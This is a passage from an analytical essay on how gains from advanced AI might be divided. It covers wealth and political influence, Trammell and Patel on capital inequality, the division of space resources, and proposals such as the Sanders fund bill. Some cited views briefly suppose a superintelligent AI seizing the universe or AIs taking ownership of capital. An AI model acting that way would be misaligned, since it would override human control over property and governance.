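Money can also influence lawmakers without changing who wins elections. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it. A lawmaker who drops an AI bill because a super PAC might spend $8 million against her is under its influence even if the PAC never spends a dollar. This closely matches Scanlon's second strand, and election results would not reveal it. White argues that the losses of 2026 have given lawmakers less reason to be afraid.

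Donors also give to people who are almost certain to win. Citation Needed's *Elections* records $108,887 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both held safe seats, so the donors can hardly have expected to affect the results. They may have wanted access or goodwill.

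### Insulation or narrower holdings

To prevent this kind of control, a society can limit the influence of wealth over politics and companies, or it can reduce the differences in wealth. Ways to limit that influence include caps on political spending, rules that give shareholders equal votes, and antitrust law.

The best argument for insulation is that it removes the control but leaves people the money. Moving from Moderate to Equal would cost each of the ninety $30,000 a year. They would probably prefer to keep that money if voting rules could stop the ten from dominating the companies. Narrowing the gap in holdings may not be enough, since a united group of ten had an 83% chance of winning under Equal when the others voted at random. A government that took over the ten's shares would also acquire whatever control came with them.

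Limits on political spending can in principle work however large the gap is. Suppose each person needs $50,000 a year to live on and could spend the rest on politics. Under Moderate, the ten together have $3.5 million a year to spare and the ninety have $2.7 million. Under Steep, the ten have $9.5 million, about 21 times the ninety's $450,000. With a limit of $1,000 per person, the ten could spend $10,000 in total and the ninety $90,000 under either scheme.

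Antitrust law addresses a different kind of control. If five companies offer medical AI instead of one, a hospital that has a dispute with its supplier can switch to another, which addresses the complaint about options. Having five suppliers does less to address the second complaint if the same ten people own them all.

The strongest case for narrowing holdings is that people with large holdings find ways around rules. In the example, the ten could match the ninety's $90,000 by getting 0.84% of their spare money past the limit under Steep, or 2.3% under Moderate. These figures assume that all of the ninety give the maximum. If only one in ten of them did, the ten would outspend them without breaking any rule.

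The 2026 elections suggest that such leaks are a serious problem. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this violates disclosure rules. Citation Needed lists another affiliated group, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

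Robeyns makes a related argument that formal rules have limited effect, because rich people also have influence through the think tanks they fund, the media they own and the people they know. They can also threaten to move their investments, which costs them nothing if the threat works. And the lawmakers who write and enforce the rules are the people the money is meant to influence. In the United States, the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that limits on independent political spending violate freedom of speech, so the most obvious way to insulate politics from wealth is unavailable there unless the court reverses its position or the country amends its constitution.

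Advanced AI could make insulation harder to maintain. Citizens can now resist the rich partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. To preserve democratic checks if this bargaining power shrinks, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes giving citizens wide access to very capable AI advisers, requiring AI systems to follow the law, and having armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. These new forms of insulation, like the old ones, would need somebody to enforce them.

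The two approaches work better together, because the ten can evade a given rule more easily when they have more to spend. The ninety have no reason to accept Steep and rely on insulation alone, since Moderate narrows the gap and also pays them $25,000 more a year. They do have a reason to rely on insulation under Moderate, since moving to Equal would cost them $30,000 a year. The control objection therefore counts heavily against Steep, but it supports Equal only if insulation would fail under Moderate and the resulting control would be worse for the ninety than that loss.

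### Testing insulation

Researchers cannot tell from election results alone whether insulating politics from wealth works. They would need to compare places with similar wealth gaps before and after those places introduced spending limits, and to look at which bills lawmakers dropped or weakened as well as who won. They would also need surveys designed to reach the very rich, to learn what they want.

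Fear is harder to measure, but one way is to compare lawmakers seeking re-election with those who are retiring, since a super PAC cannot threaten to defeat someone who is not running again. Suppose a super PAC network announced a large fund to oppose AI regulation. If lawmakers seeking re-election then became less willing to support regulation, while similar retiring colleagues did not, the threat would be a likely explanation. If both groups behaved alike, control through fear would look less serious, at least in legislatures.

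The share of money that escapes a limit also matters, because it determines how wide a gap in wealth the limit can withstand. Investigators could estimate this share by tracing funds through companies and nonprofits after a limit took effect. If the limit held for one election, that would be only weak evidence that it works, since donors would still be learning how to get around it. It would be stronger evidence if the limit held for several elections while donors' fortunes kept growing.

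## How unequal holdings could become, and for how long

Limits on political spending are harder to enforce when fortunes keep growing. The worked example covers only one year, but if the ten invest part of their income, the gap between them and the ninety may be wider the next year. In the past, economic forces tended to limit this kind of growth in inequality. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that advanced AI would probably remove those forces.

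The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. In his account, only a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why wages used to limit inequality

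Until now, capital has needed workers to make use of it. When the rich accumulate machines faster than the number of workers grows, there are fewer workers per machine, so each extra machine earns less and returns on capital fall. Wages rise because each worker has more machines to use and so becomes more valuable.

Trammell and Patel compare owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more. But if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before. The benefit goes to everyone who drinks the water. This helps explain why capital has historically received only 20–40% of national income in rich countries, even though the rich kept saving.

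If robots could do every job, a new robot would not need a worker to operate it, so it would stay useful no matter how many others there were. Owners of capital would eventually receive almost all income, and incomes would become about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

### The size of the gap

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It equals half the average difference between what two randomly chosen people have, divided by the average amount per person. The table compares two of the schemes with figures from Trammell and Patel.

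| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---:|
| Moderate | 0.26 |
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Steep | 0.57 |
| Highest recorded for any country's income (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | Over 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (illustrative) | 0.95 |

If all Americans held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for US income to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. For comparison, the coefficient would be 0.95 if five of every 100 people split all the income equally. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy. Companies produce these things, but the richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

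Inequality would settle at such a level only if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. Trammell and Patel doubt that people will save equally or earn equal returns. Some of the fastest-growing firms accept money only from large investors, and private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

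Small differences in returns can greatly widen gaps in wealth over time. Suppose one person has ten times as much capital as another and earns 6% a year while the other earns 5%, and both reinvest everything. After a century, the richer person has about 26 times as much capital, and after two centuries about 67 times as much.

The next table applies the same growth rates to incomes under Moderate.

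| Years | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Gap | Part of the total going to the 10 | Gini coefficient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $80,000 | $400,000 | 5 to 1 | 36% | 0.26 |
| 100 | $10.5 million | $136 million | 13 to 1 | 59% | 0.49 |
| 200 | $1.4 billion | $46 billion | 33 to 1 | 79% | 0.69 |

Everyone becomes extremely rich, but after 136 years Moderate is as unequal as Steep. If votes in the AI companies follow income, the ten hold a majority after 62 years. People who chose Moderate to avoid the ten's control would therefore only have postponed it, unless they also adopted rules to limit the influence of wealth over the companies.

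### Why the gap might last

People without capital can now catch up by working, and new entrepreneurs sometimes become richer than the heirs to old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect both to stop once AI does the work, including the entrepreneur's. A family that spent its fortune could then never earn it back. Knowing this, parents would probably use more trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money quickly.

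The same reasoning applies to countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and employ underused workers more productively. If labour no longer matters, each country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but they account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

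Automation strengthens the case for sharing in one respect. If AI does the work, society no longer needs to reward people's effort, and that need was part of the case for Moderate. But saving would matter more than it does today, because the economy would grow by accumulating capital. A tax that discouraged saving would therefore slow growth.

Owners could also move their capital more easily. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and responds to a tax in one by making all new investments in the other. At a 5% return, the untaxed country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxed one after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They also think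 countries would find it harder to agree on such a tax than they do now.

### How much the argument assumes

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero. Even if machines could easily replace workers, that would happen only if they were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit. Investors stop adding capital when the return is too low to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, and rapid progress increases depreciation by making last year's equipment obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, compared with the usual assumption of 5–10% for capital in general. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60% or 80% and stop there.

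This is a good objection to the endpoint, but incomes could still be extremely unequal. Suppose capital received 70% of income, everyone earned the same wage and the Gini coefficient for capital income was 0.95. The coefficient for total income would be about 0.67, above the South African record. The objection is stronger against taxing capital early. As long as employers still need workers, a tax that reduces investment also lowers wages, so the ninety might pay part of it.

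Other critics think Trammell and Patel's model leaves out larger changes. It assumes that humans will still own the capital, that governments will be able to tax it and that courts will enforce claims of any size. One commenter on their essay argued that AIs would end up owning the capital because they would understand new kinds of investment better than humans. The human share would then fall towards zero, and inequality among humans would be a minor problem.

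*On Owning Galaxies* goes further and gives reasons to doubt that property rights would survive at all. Ownership depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and a superintelligent AI would have more power than any court. The Aztecs' wealth did not stop the Spanish from taking their gold. An AI that wanted the universe for itself would have no reason to honour people's shares, and an AI that cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

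Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in the comments that property surviving is one of several possibilities. He agreed that nobody will get anything if AI is hostile, but said an AI might follow its developers' specification, which could tell it to serve its users and obey the law. Governments and companies would then probably keep money and property, partly because the people in charge are rich and partly because nobody would have time to replace the system.

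Alexander's reply seems right that nobody can rule this outcome out. But the outcome would depend on what people had told the AI to protect. If the ten still own most of the capital in a thousand years, it will be because somebody chose to have machines enforce their claims, which is partly a decision about distribution.

*Liberalism Forever* (Salib 2026) is more hopeful about how long inequality would last. It argues that people who fear permanent lock-in underestimate how often market democracies have avoided predicted crises. But that record comes from a time when citizens had bargaining power that advanced AI may take away. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because new technology would let many of them cause serious destruction. A reader objected that biological weapons threaten humans much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such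 a state might also see a large human population as a danger and control it more closely.

### Plan A and the division of space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published by a group of forecasters in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasters named it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that every citizen receives a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. AI also cures various diseases, and humans keep control of ordinary policy.

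The dispute concerns the epilogue, where people divide up the resources of space. Everyone receives a claim but can trade it for assets on Earth. Wealthy people buy many of these claims, so permanent ownership of galaxies ends up reflecting the distribution of wealth before advanced AI. People with less are still rich by today's standards.

There is a serious case for accepting this inequality. The scenario treats massive redistribution as politically out of reach, so a plan that depends on it might never happen. The surplus is so large that nearly everyone gains compared with today, which gives powerful people less reason to oppose a slower and safer path to superintelligence. Universal rules forbid slavery and torture, however much someone owns. The supplement on space governance also recognises that people will compete for position during the transition if they expect bargaining power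 to determine their share. It considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing 10% of resources immediately, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium.

The epilogue resembles Nozick's Chamberlain example on a vast scale. People start with broadly distributed claims, some choose to sell, and the result is very unequal. If everyone is entitled to their original claim and nobody is deceived, Nozick would see no injustice. The main difference is that Chamberlain's fans could earn more money the following week, while someone who sells a galaxy may never get another.

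Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten) argues that people in Silicon Valley should stop worrying about falling into a permanent underclass. Even if a few oligarchs owned everything, he writes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so the worst case would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. This is partly a joke, but the argument depends on a gift, and a person who lives on someone else's generosity can be very comfortable and still be in that person's power. Alexander has also been more doubtful, granting in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten) that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of space for eternity "may feel weird and bad", even if the poor live like kings.

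### Years of life

Critics of the epilogue reply that the gap would be in how long people live rather than in luxuries. If people could live for as long as they had energy to run on, a thousand galaxies might support a life a thousand times as long as one galaxy would, whereas a larger house soon stops adding much to a person's life. The person with one galaxy would live for an extraordinarily long time but still die much earlier than a richer neighbour, because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when advanced AI arrived. Critics also point out that poor people in rich countries today are well off by medieval standards, yet some still die because they ration medicine or have no home.

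This raises the stakes, but it also removes the argument that a transfer helps the poor more than it hurts the rich. If every galaxy adds the same number of years to anyone's life, moving galaxies from one person to another doesn't increase the total years lived.

Suppose a society can take 100 galaxies from someone who has 1,000 and give one each to 100 people who have one. The rich person's life becomes 10% shorter, and each of the others lives twice as long. If only the number of years mattered, the rich person would have by far the largest complaint, because they would lose 100 times as many years as each of the others would gain. On the logarithmic scale, the rich person's complaint against the transfer is 0.11, and each of the others has a complaint of 0.69 against not making it. So the critics must also claim that extra years matter more to people who would otherwise have far fewer.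 This is plausible, but someone who holds the sufficiency view might answer that a billion years is enough for anyone.

The critics could also argue that everyone has an equal claim to what nobody made. No company built the distant galaxies, and no investor took a risk to create them, so the libertarian and incentive arguments for the ten's income under Moderate are much weaker here. The owners might still claim credit for the probes that reach those galaxies.

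### Unsaleable and staged shares

One proposed remedy is to give everyone a share of space resources that they cannot sell. The ban on sales would also have to cover loans secured on the share and very long leases, since a thousand-year lease is close to a sale. People in the United States already cannot sign away their Social Security benefits, and many countries forbid the sale of organs.

Russia's experience in the 1990s shows the risk of allowing sales. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. People who receive a claim to a galaxy may be even less able to judge its value, especially if the buyer has a better AI adviser.

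A ban on sales would also harm some of the people it protects. Someone who had no use for a distant galaxy and wanted medical treatment now would have a real complaint against a rule that forbade the exchange. The complaint would be weaker if everyone already had a large dividend, as in Plan A. Society could also weaken it by letting people sell what their share produces over a limited period, such as twenty years, while keeping the share itself.

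Another proposal is to release resources in stages. Society would first allocate everything within 1,000 light-years and decide later about each further 1,000-light-year shell. If matter were spread evenly, the first allocation would cover only 0.1% of the matter within 10,000 light-years, so later generations would decide about nearly all of it. They could also correct mistakes from earlier rounds.

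Staged release has problems too. People who did well in the first round might use their resources to make themselves more capable and win later rounds. Others might copy themselves to collect more shares. Treating all the copies as one person would prevent this, but it would raise the same difficulty as making copies share a vote.

Both remedies need enforcement over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that people in one galaxy might not learn for millions of years that someone had seized another. It develops a suggestion from the AI 2040 supplement that every probe should carry a superintelligent AI to prevent such violations on the spot. The AI would have overwhelming power in each colony, and bad rules could become permanent. Forethought would therefore let legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a vote, and would probably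 oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow code. But such a system could enforce permanent private ownership just as well as unsaleable shares, so people would still have to decide which of the two it should enforce.

### A principle with no end date

Under Scanlon's test, which compares individuals' complaints, a permanent inequality is not clearly more objectionable than a temporary one. If people live for about 80 years and the gap stays the same, each later generation adds more people with the same complaint, but no one has a larger complaint. If people stop dying, a poorer person has a larger complaint because they bear the loss forever, but so does a rich person whose holdings society reduces.

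Permanence matters more because the reasons for the inequality can stop applying. A century after society adopts Moderate, the ten's heirs can't say that their own work raised everyone's income, and if AI manages the capital, they may not work at all. They can still say that their parents relied on being able to leave them the money.

Suppose that in year 100 society restores the original gap of five to one without changing the total. Each of the ninety's heirs would have $16.5 million a year instead of $10.5 million, and each of the ten's heirs would have $82 million instead of $136 million. On the logarithmic scale, the ten's heirs have a complaint of 0.50 against the reset, and the ninety's heirs have a complaint of 0.45 against keeping the current shares. These complaints are almost equal if we consider only money. But the ninety's heirs can add that they have no way to catch up through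 their own efforts, and that the ten's heirs now hold a majority of the votes in the companies. These additional reasons seem strong enough to justify the reset.

The ten can again appeal to security. This is a good objection to a surprise confiscation, but society could announce the reset from the start. If the reset came after a century, it might do little to weaken the original incentive. An investor who discounts future income at 5% a year values the first hundred years of a constant income at more than 99% of what it would be worth if it never ended.

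This estimate is too optimistic for very patient savers, who care about the distant future and whom Trammell and Patel expect to own the most. As the reset approached, owners would also have a reason to spend their capital, which would slow growth. Trammell and Patel think taxes on large inheritances would do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital, partly because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But if AI greatly extends life, there may be few inheritances to tax, so society would need to set fixed dates for resets instead.

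A principle that is acceptable for one generation can therefore be unacceptable if it has no end date, provided that a version with reviews would bring most of the same benefits. If review is impossible, for example because the owners have already left for distant galaxies with their own AI systems, people would have to make the first division much more carefully. They would not know what the resources were worth or what later people would need, and those who ended up with less could not correct a mistake. The people making the division would therefore have a reason to start closer to equal shares than they would if it could be revised later.

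## What current proposals for sharing AI gains would make equal

No government has decided how to divide the gains from advanced AI, but politicians, economists and AI companies have all made proposals. Many would give everyone the same amount of cash, services or ownership. People who receive equal amounts of one can still have very unequal amounts of the others.

### Four ways to share

Trammell and Ho describe four main types of scheme. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. With universal basic services, it gives everyone free services that cover basic needs, including food and housing. Universal basic capital gives people assets, such as shares in AI firms, so that they can live off the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns the capital and distributes the income. Alaska's fund pays residents in cash, whereas Norway's helps fund public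 services, so it is closer to universal basic services.

Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. Gifts from the rich give them none, and a basic income gives them only the little control they have as voters. A sovereign wealth fund gives them more, because the state also has a shareholder's rights. Universal basic capital gives those rights to citizens directly. Trammell and Ho do not rank basic services.

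The next table applies some of these schemes to Steep. It assumes that all income comes from shares in AI companies, that each share carries one vote, and that redistribution doesn't shrink the total.

| Change to Steep | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Part of total income going to the 10 | Votes held by the 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $55,000 | $1,000,000 | 67% | 67% |
| $20,000 for everyone, from new money | $75,000 | $1,020,000 | 60% | 67% |
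| $20,000 for everyone, from a tax on the ten | $75,000 | $820,000 | 55% | 67% |
| Half of all shares to a public fund that pays everyone equally | $102,000 | $575,000 | 38% | 33% |
| Half of all shares to the 100 people equally | $102,000 | $575,000 | 38% | 38% |

Paying everyone $20,000 makes a large difference to the ninety, but the ten still receive most of the income and keep their majority stake in the companies.

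The last two rows have the same incomes but distribute control differently. A public fund with half the votes can block any decision that needs a majority. If people hold the shares themselves, the ninety together have 62% of the votes, but the ten need support from only 17 of them and would almost always get their way if the ninety voted at random. A fund that represented citizens faithfully might therefore protect them better than their own shares would. Trammell and Ho similarly note that control has more than one dimension.

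Assuming that the total stays the same favors the last two schemes. If taking half the shares discouraged investment, the total could fall by about 22% before each of the ninety received less than the $80,000 they would get under Moderate.

### Cash or capital

A basic income may not last. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed skilled workers, who could strike if they were ignored. If robots do the work, people who live on public payments can't threaten to withhold their labour. They reply that rich countries already support many people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and the elderly. This is somewhat reassuring, but those payments developed in countries where most voters were workers or related to workers.

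A government could answer the worry by giving people cash, which they could use to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People may save too little or invest badly, large investors can get into private firms that small ones cannot, and concentrated ownership may harm people who had no part in the sale. The last reason is the most relevant to the objection about control. In the last row of the table, the ten would regain a majority if only 24 of the ninety sold their allotted shares to them. Each seller would get the full price, but the loss of control would fall on all ninety. This is a reason to prohibit selling the shares, or at least their votes.

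Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens "kill switches", devices that would let each owner shut down or even destroy particular machines. They offer this mainly as an extreme case and warn that it could be immensely risky. Citizens with such switches would have equal power but would not be safe, like the two farmers who could each cut off the other's water.

### Cash or services

Equal cash payments work poorly when people's needs differ. Someone among the ninety whose care costs $30,000 a year would have $45,000 left after receiving the $20,000 payment and paying for care, while the rest of the ninety would have $75,000. If ten of the 100 people needed this care, providing it free would cost the government $300,000 a year, while giving all 100 enough cash to pay for it would cost $3 million.

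Free services leave people less choice, because officials decide what counts as a need. They also give everyone equal access, but healthy people use them less and so get less out of them. Healthy people have no ground for complaint if the government's duty is to care for everyone, but they would if the money were a common inheritance in which each person had a share.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 18 June. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so its present owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other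 businesses would first have to split off the AI part.

The government could spend 5% of the fund's market value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, estimates that this could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill does not require equal payments. Congress would decide how to divide the money between direct payments and goods such as health care, education and housing.

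The amount of cash available is also unclear. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come largely from dividends. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 per person. The payments would also vary from year to year. Alaska's dividend, which the bill cites, was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A dividend like this treats residents equally but does not guarantee them a minimum.

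The bill would do far more to share control of AI companies than a cash payment would. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of a company's profits, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Even so, a party that held the presidency and both chambers would write every list, and AI companies could try to influence the politicians writing them.

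Some critics share Sanders's goals. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate valuations, though it does not reject the idea outright. It argues that the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor if the fund's value depended on Nvidia's. The bill guards against this by giving the commission goals other than profit. But voters would still have a stake in the companies' value, since a safety rule that cut it by 10% could reduce each person's $1,000 a year by about $100.

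Other objections concern incentives. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the threshold would probably cover many firms besides the industry's leaders. The threshold is also abrupt, since a company with receipts of $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe half its equity. Analysts quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect companies to move abroad. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill would still tax a company that left if it kept its American management or most of its shareholders. Those rules would not stop investors from backing new firms elsewhere.

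Prospect raises the opposite worry, that the public might acquire a share of wildly overpriced businesses. The fund would pay nothing for its shares, so it would lose no invested money in a crash, but people who had come to rely on the dividend would lose income.

The bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no further progress. In June it had no cosponsors (Fortune, 2026), and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The Democrats won the November elections, but Republicans keep control until the present Congress ends in January 2027. The bill will lapse then, and someone would have to reintroduce it. President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies,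 but he has not settled their size. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. That would be a form of universal basic capital limited to the young.

### Offers from the AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory" and as a starting point for discussion. One is a Public Wealth Fund whose returns "could be distributed directly to citizens" whatever their starting wealth (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The company also argues, as The Decoder reports, that access to AI should be as fundamental to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity, which makes it closer to a basic service than to a payment from the fund.

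OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving 5% of the company to a national fund. The Fulcrum estimates that the fund would hold about $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta did the same. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American a little under $120. A 5% stake would also do little to spread control. Under Steep, the ten would still have 64% of the votes after giving up that stake.

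Tech Policy Press calls OpenAI's document a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy. A self-interested company can still have a good idea, but unlike a tax, a gift is whatever size the giver chooses. People who think they have a claim to part of the gains would object to relying on the owners' generosity, even if the payments were large.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes measures in stages. While most people can still find work, he favours better data on job losses, training grants, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he thinks governments will probably need to provide long-term income support. This could be universal capital accounts, or a basic income paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital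 gains tax. Anthropic published a policy framework on job displacement alongside the essay, but the essay's proposals on income support are brief and give no amounts.

Wage insurance does not aim at equality. Suppose it covers half of any loss, and two people's pay falls by 30%, one's from $200,000 to $140,000 and the other's from $40,000 to $28,000. The first gets $30,000 and the second gets $6,000, so the first still has five times the second's income. People who were never employed get nothing. Wage insurance can be a sensible way to protect people's plans, which both rich and poor have reason to want, but that does not justify the income gap it preserves.

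Amodei also suspects that powerful AI could make growth so robust that governments no longer have to worry much about encouraging it. If he is right, it becomes harder to defend the assumption that a more equal division would greatly reduce the total, and harder to justify giving the ten as much as they get under Moderate. But as Trammell and Patel argued, an automated economy might depend even more on saving than today's does.

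### A share in return for public help

Byrne has suggested a National AI Dividend Fund for the UK, though the proposal is not yet a bill. The permanent public fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets helped to create private value. Byrne's examples include faster connections to the electricity grid, which data centres badly need. Some companies, including Microsoft, have been offered connection dates as late as 2033.

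A company that gives up shares for a faster grid connection has agreed to the deal, so this fund is less open to Nozick's objection than a compulsory transfer would be. A libertarian could still complain that the state controls the grid queue and is charging for something the company cannot get elsewhere. The fund is also narrower, because it would give British people a claim only where British public assets had contributed, and much of the profit from the AI they use may arise in other countries. If the public contributes only the grid connection, its share could be quite small.

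### Sharing across borders

Most of these funds would pay only the residents of one country. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to benefit humanity in general. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. A company might sign because it thinks such profits unlikely, and because nobody knows which company will earn them. This uncertainty makes the companies a little like people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, although the people who most need the money have no part in choosing the terms.

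Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company has promised to give away a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of that output. If it made a profit of $2 trillion, it would have to give away $200 billion. That is $25 each if divided equally among eight billion people, or $250 each if divided among the poorest tenth, enough to raise the income of someone on $3 a day by nearly a quarter. Equal shares would do little for anyone, so the case for giving priority to the worst off is very strong here.

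The promise would bind only the companies that made it, and a company rich enough to owe this much might be powerful enough to break it. A tax could also bind companies that hadn't made the promise, but no single government can tax every AI company for the benefit of the whole world.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three things countries could share: the proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as computing power, data and skilled people. Sharing the proceeds may do most to raise poor people's living standards, while a country that wants to shape its own technology needs the resources.

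Dennis and colleagues also warn that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly. The main chatbots are already available in most countries, though people without computers or reliable internet benefit less. Sharing may also be politically unworkable, spread dangerous capabilities or conflict with the strategic goals of the leading states.

Finally, Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. Suppose a country's hospitals run on a foreign AI system that is free as long as the country supports the provider's government at the United Nations. This helps its patients but puts its government under another's control. Dennis and colleagues note that a state seeking influence may adopt the policy to gain this control, which someone who cares about self-determination would see as a danger. They recommend starting with low-risk measures,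 such as paying for basic digital infrastructure, while governments discuss more ambitious measures with the countries those measures are meant to help.

### Whether people object to unequal or unfair shares

Polls show wide support for sharing, but they are weaker evidence of views on equality. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) produced the widely reported July figure that 69% of Americans would make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Verasight asked 849 adults about the plan, describing it only as a senator's proposal, and just 21% supported it strongly. Another 841 adults, chosen at random from the same sample, read that the senator was Sanders, and 64% supported it. Among Republicans, naming him reduced support from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The published results include no "don't know" answers,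 so some of the support may come from people without a settled view.

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Another poll, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), let people tick any AI policies they wanted from a list. A tax to fund a dividend was the most popular, but only 39.9% chose it. The survey about the stock transfer had no question about how the fund should divide its money, so a supporter could have wanted equal dividends, payments to displaced workers or better schools.

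Experiments in which people divide real money are better evidence of what they think is fair. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided whether to redistribute money between two other people who had performed a task (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). Participants' willingness to accept inequality depended much more on its cause, such as luck or merit, than on the cost of redistribution. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans accepted considerably more inequality than Norwegians, but people in both countries accepted far more when it came from merit than from luck. Adding a cost of redistribution had a negligible effect in that experiment.

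On average, people seem to object more to unfair shares than to unequal ones, but they disagree about what is fair. The view that merit justifies inequality is most common in the West, and in many countries substantial numbers of people hold egalitarian or libertarian views. Almås and colleagues also found that people around the world think luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. If people see AI fortunes as due more to luck than to merit, they may not accept them even where they would accept a surgeon's high salary.

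Costs affected people's choices so little that these results should worry anyone who hopes to persuade the public by arguing that unequal shares increase the total. But a costly transfer between two people can still help the one who has less, whereas moving from Moderate to Equal would leave each of the ninety $30,000 worse off, so the experiments do not show that people would choose Equal. Researchers could test this more directly by giving participants the same gap in AI income and varying its source (skilled engineering, early ownership or publicly produced data) and whether closing it would make the poorer person better or worse off.

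### The complaints that remain

Even a modest equal payment can reduce positional loss, though it does nothing about the ten's votes. If a tax on the ten funds the $20,000 payment, each of the ninety gets 0.50% of a fixed stock such as city land, up from 0.37%. The ninety would then be better off than under Equal unless such goods made up more than 37% of what they cared about. Under the original Steep, that threshold was 9%.

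The table compares the proposals on the assumption that governments and companies carry them out as described.

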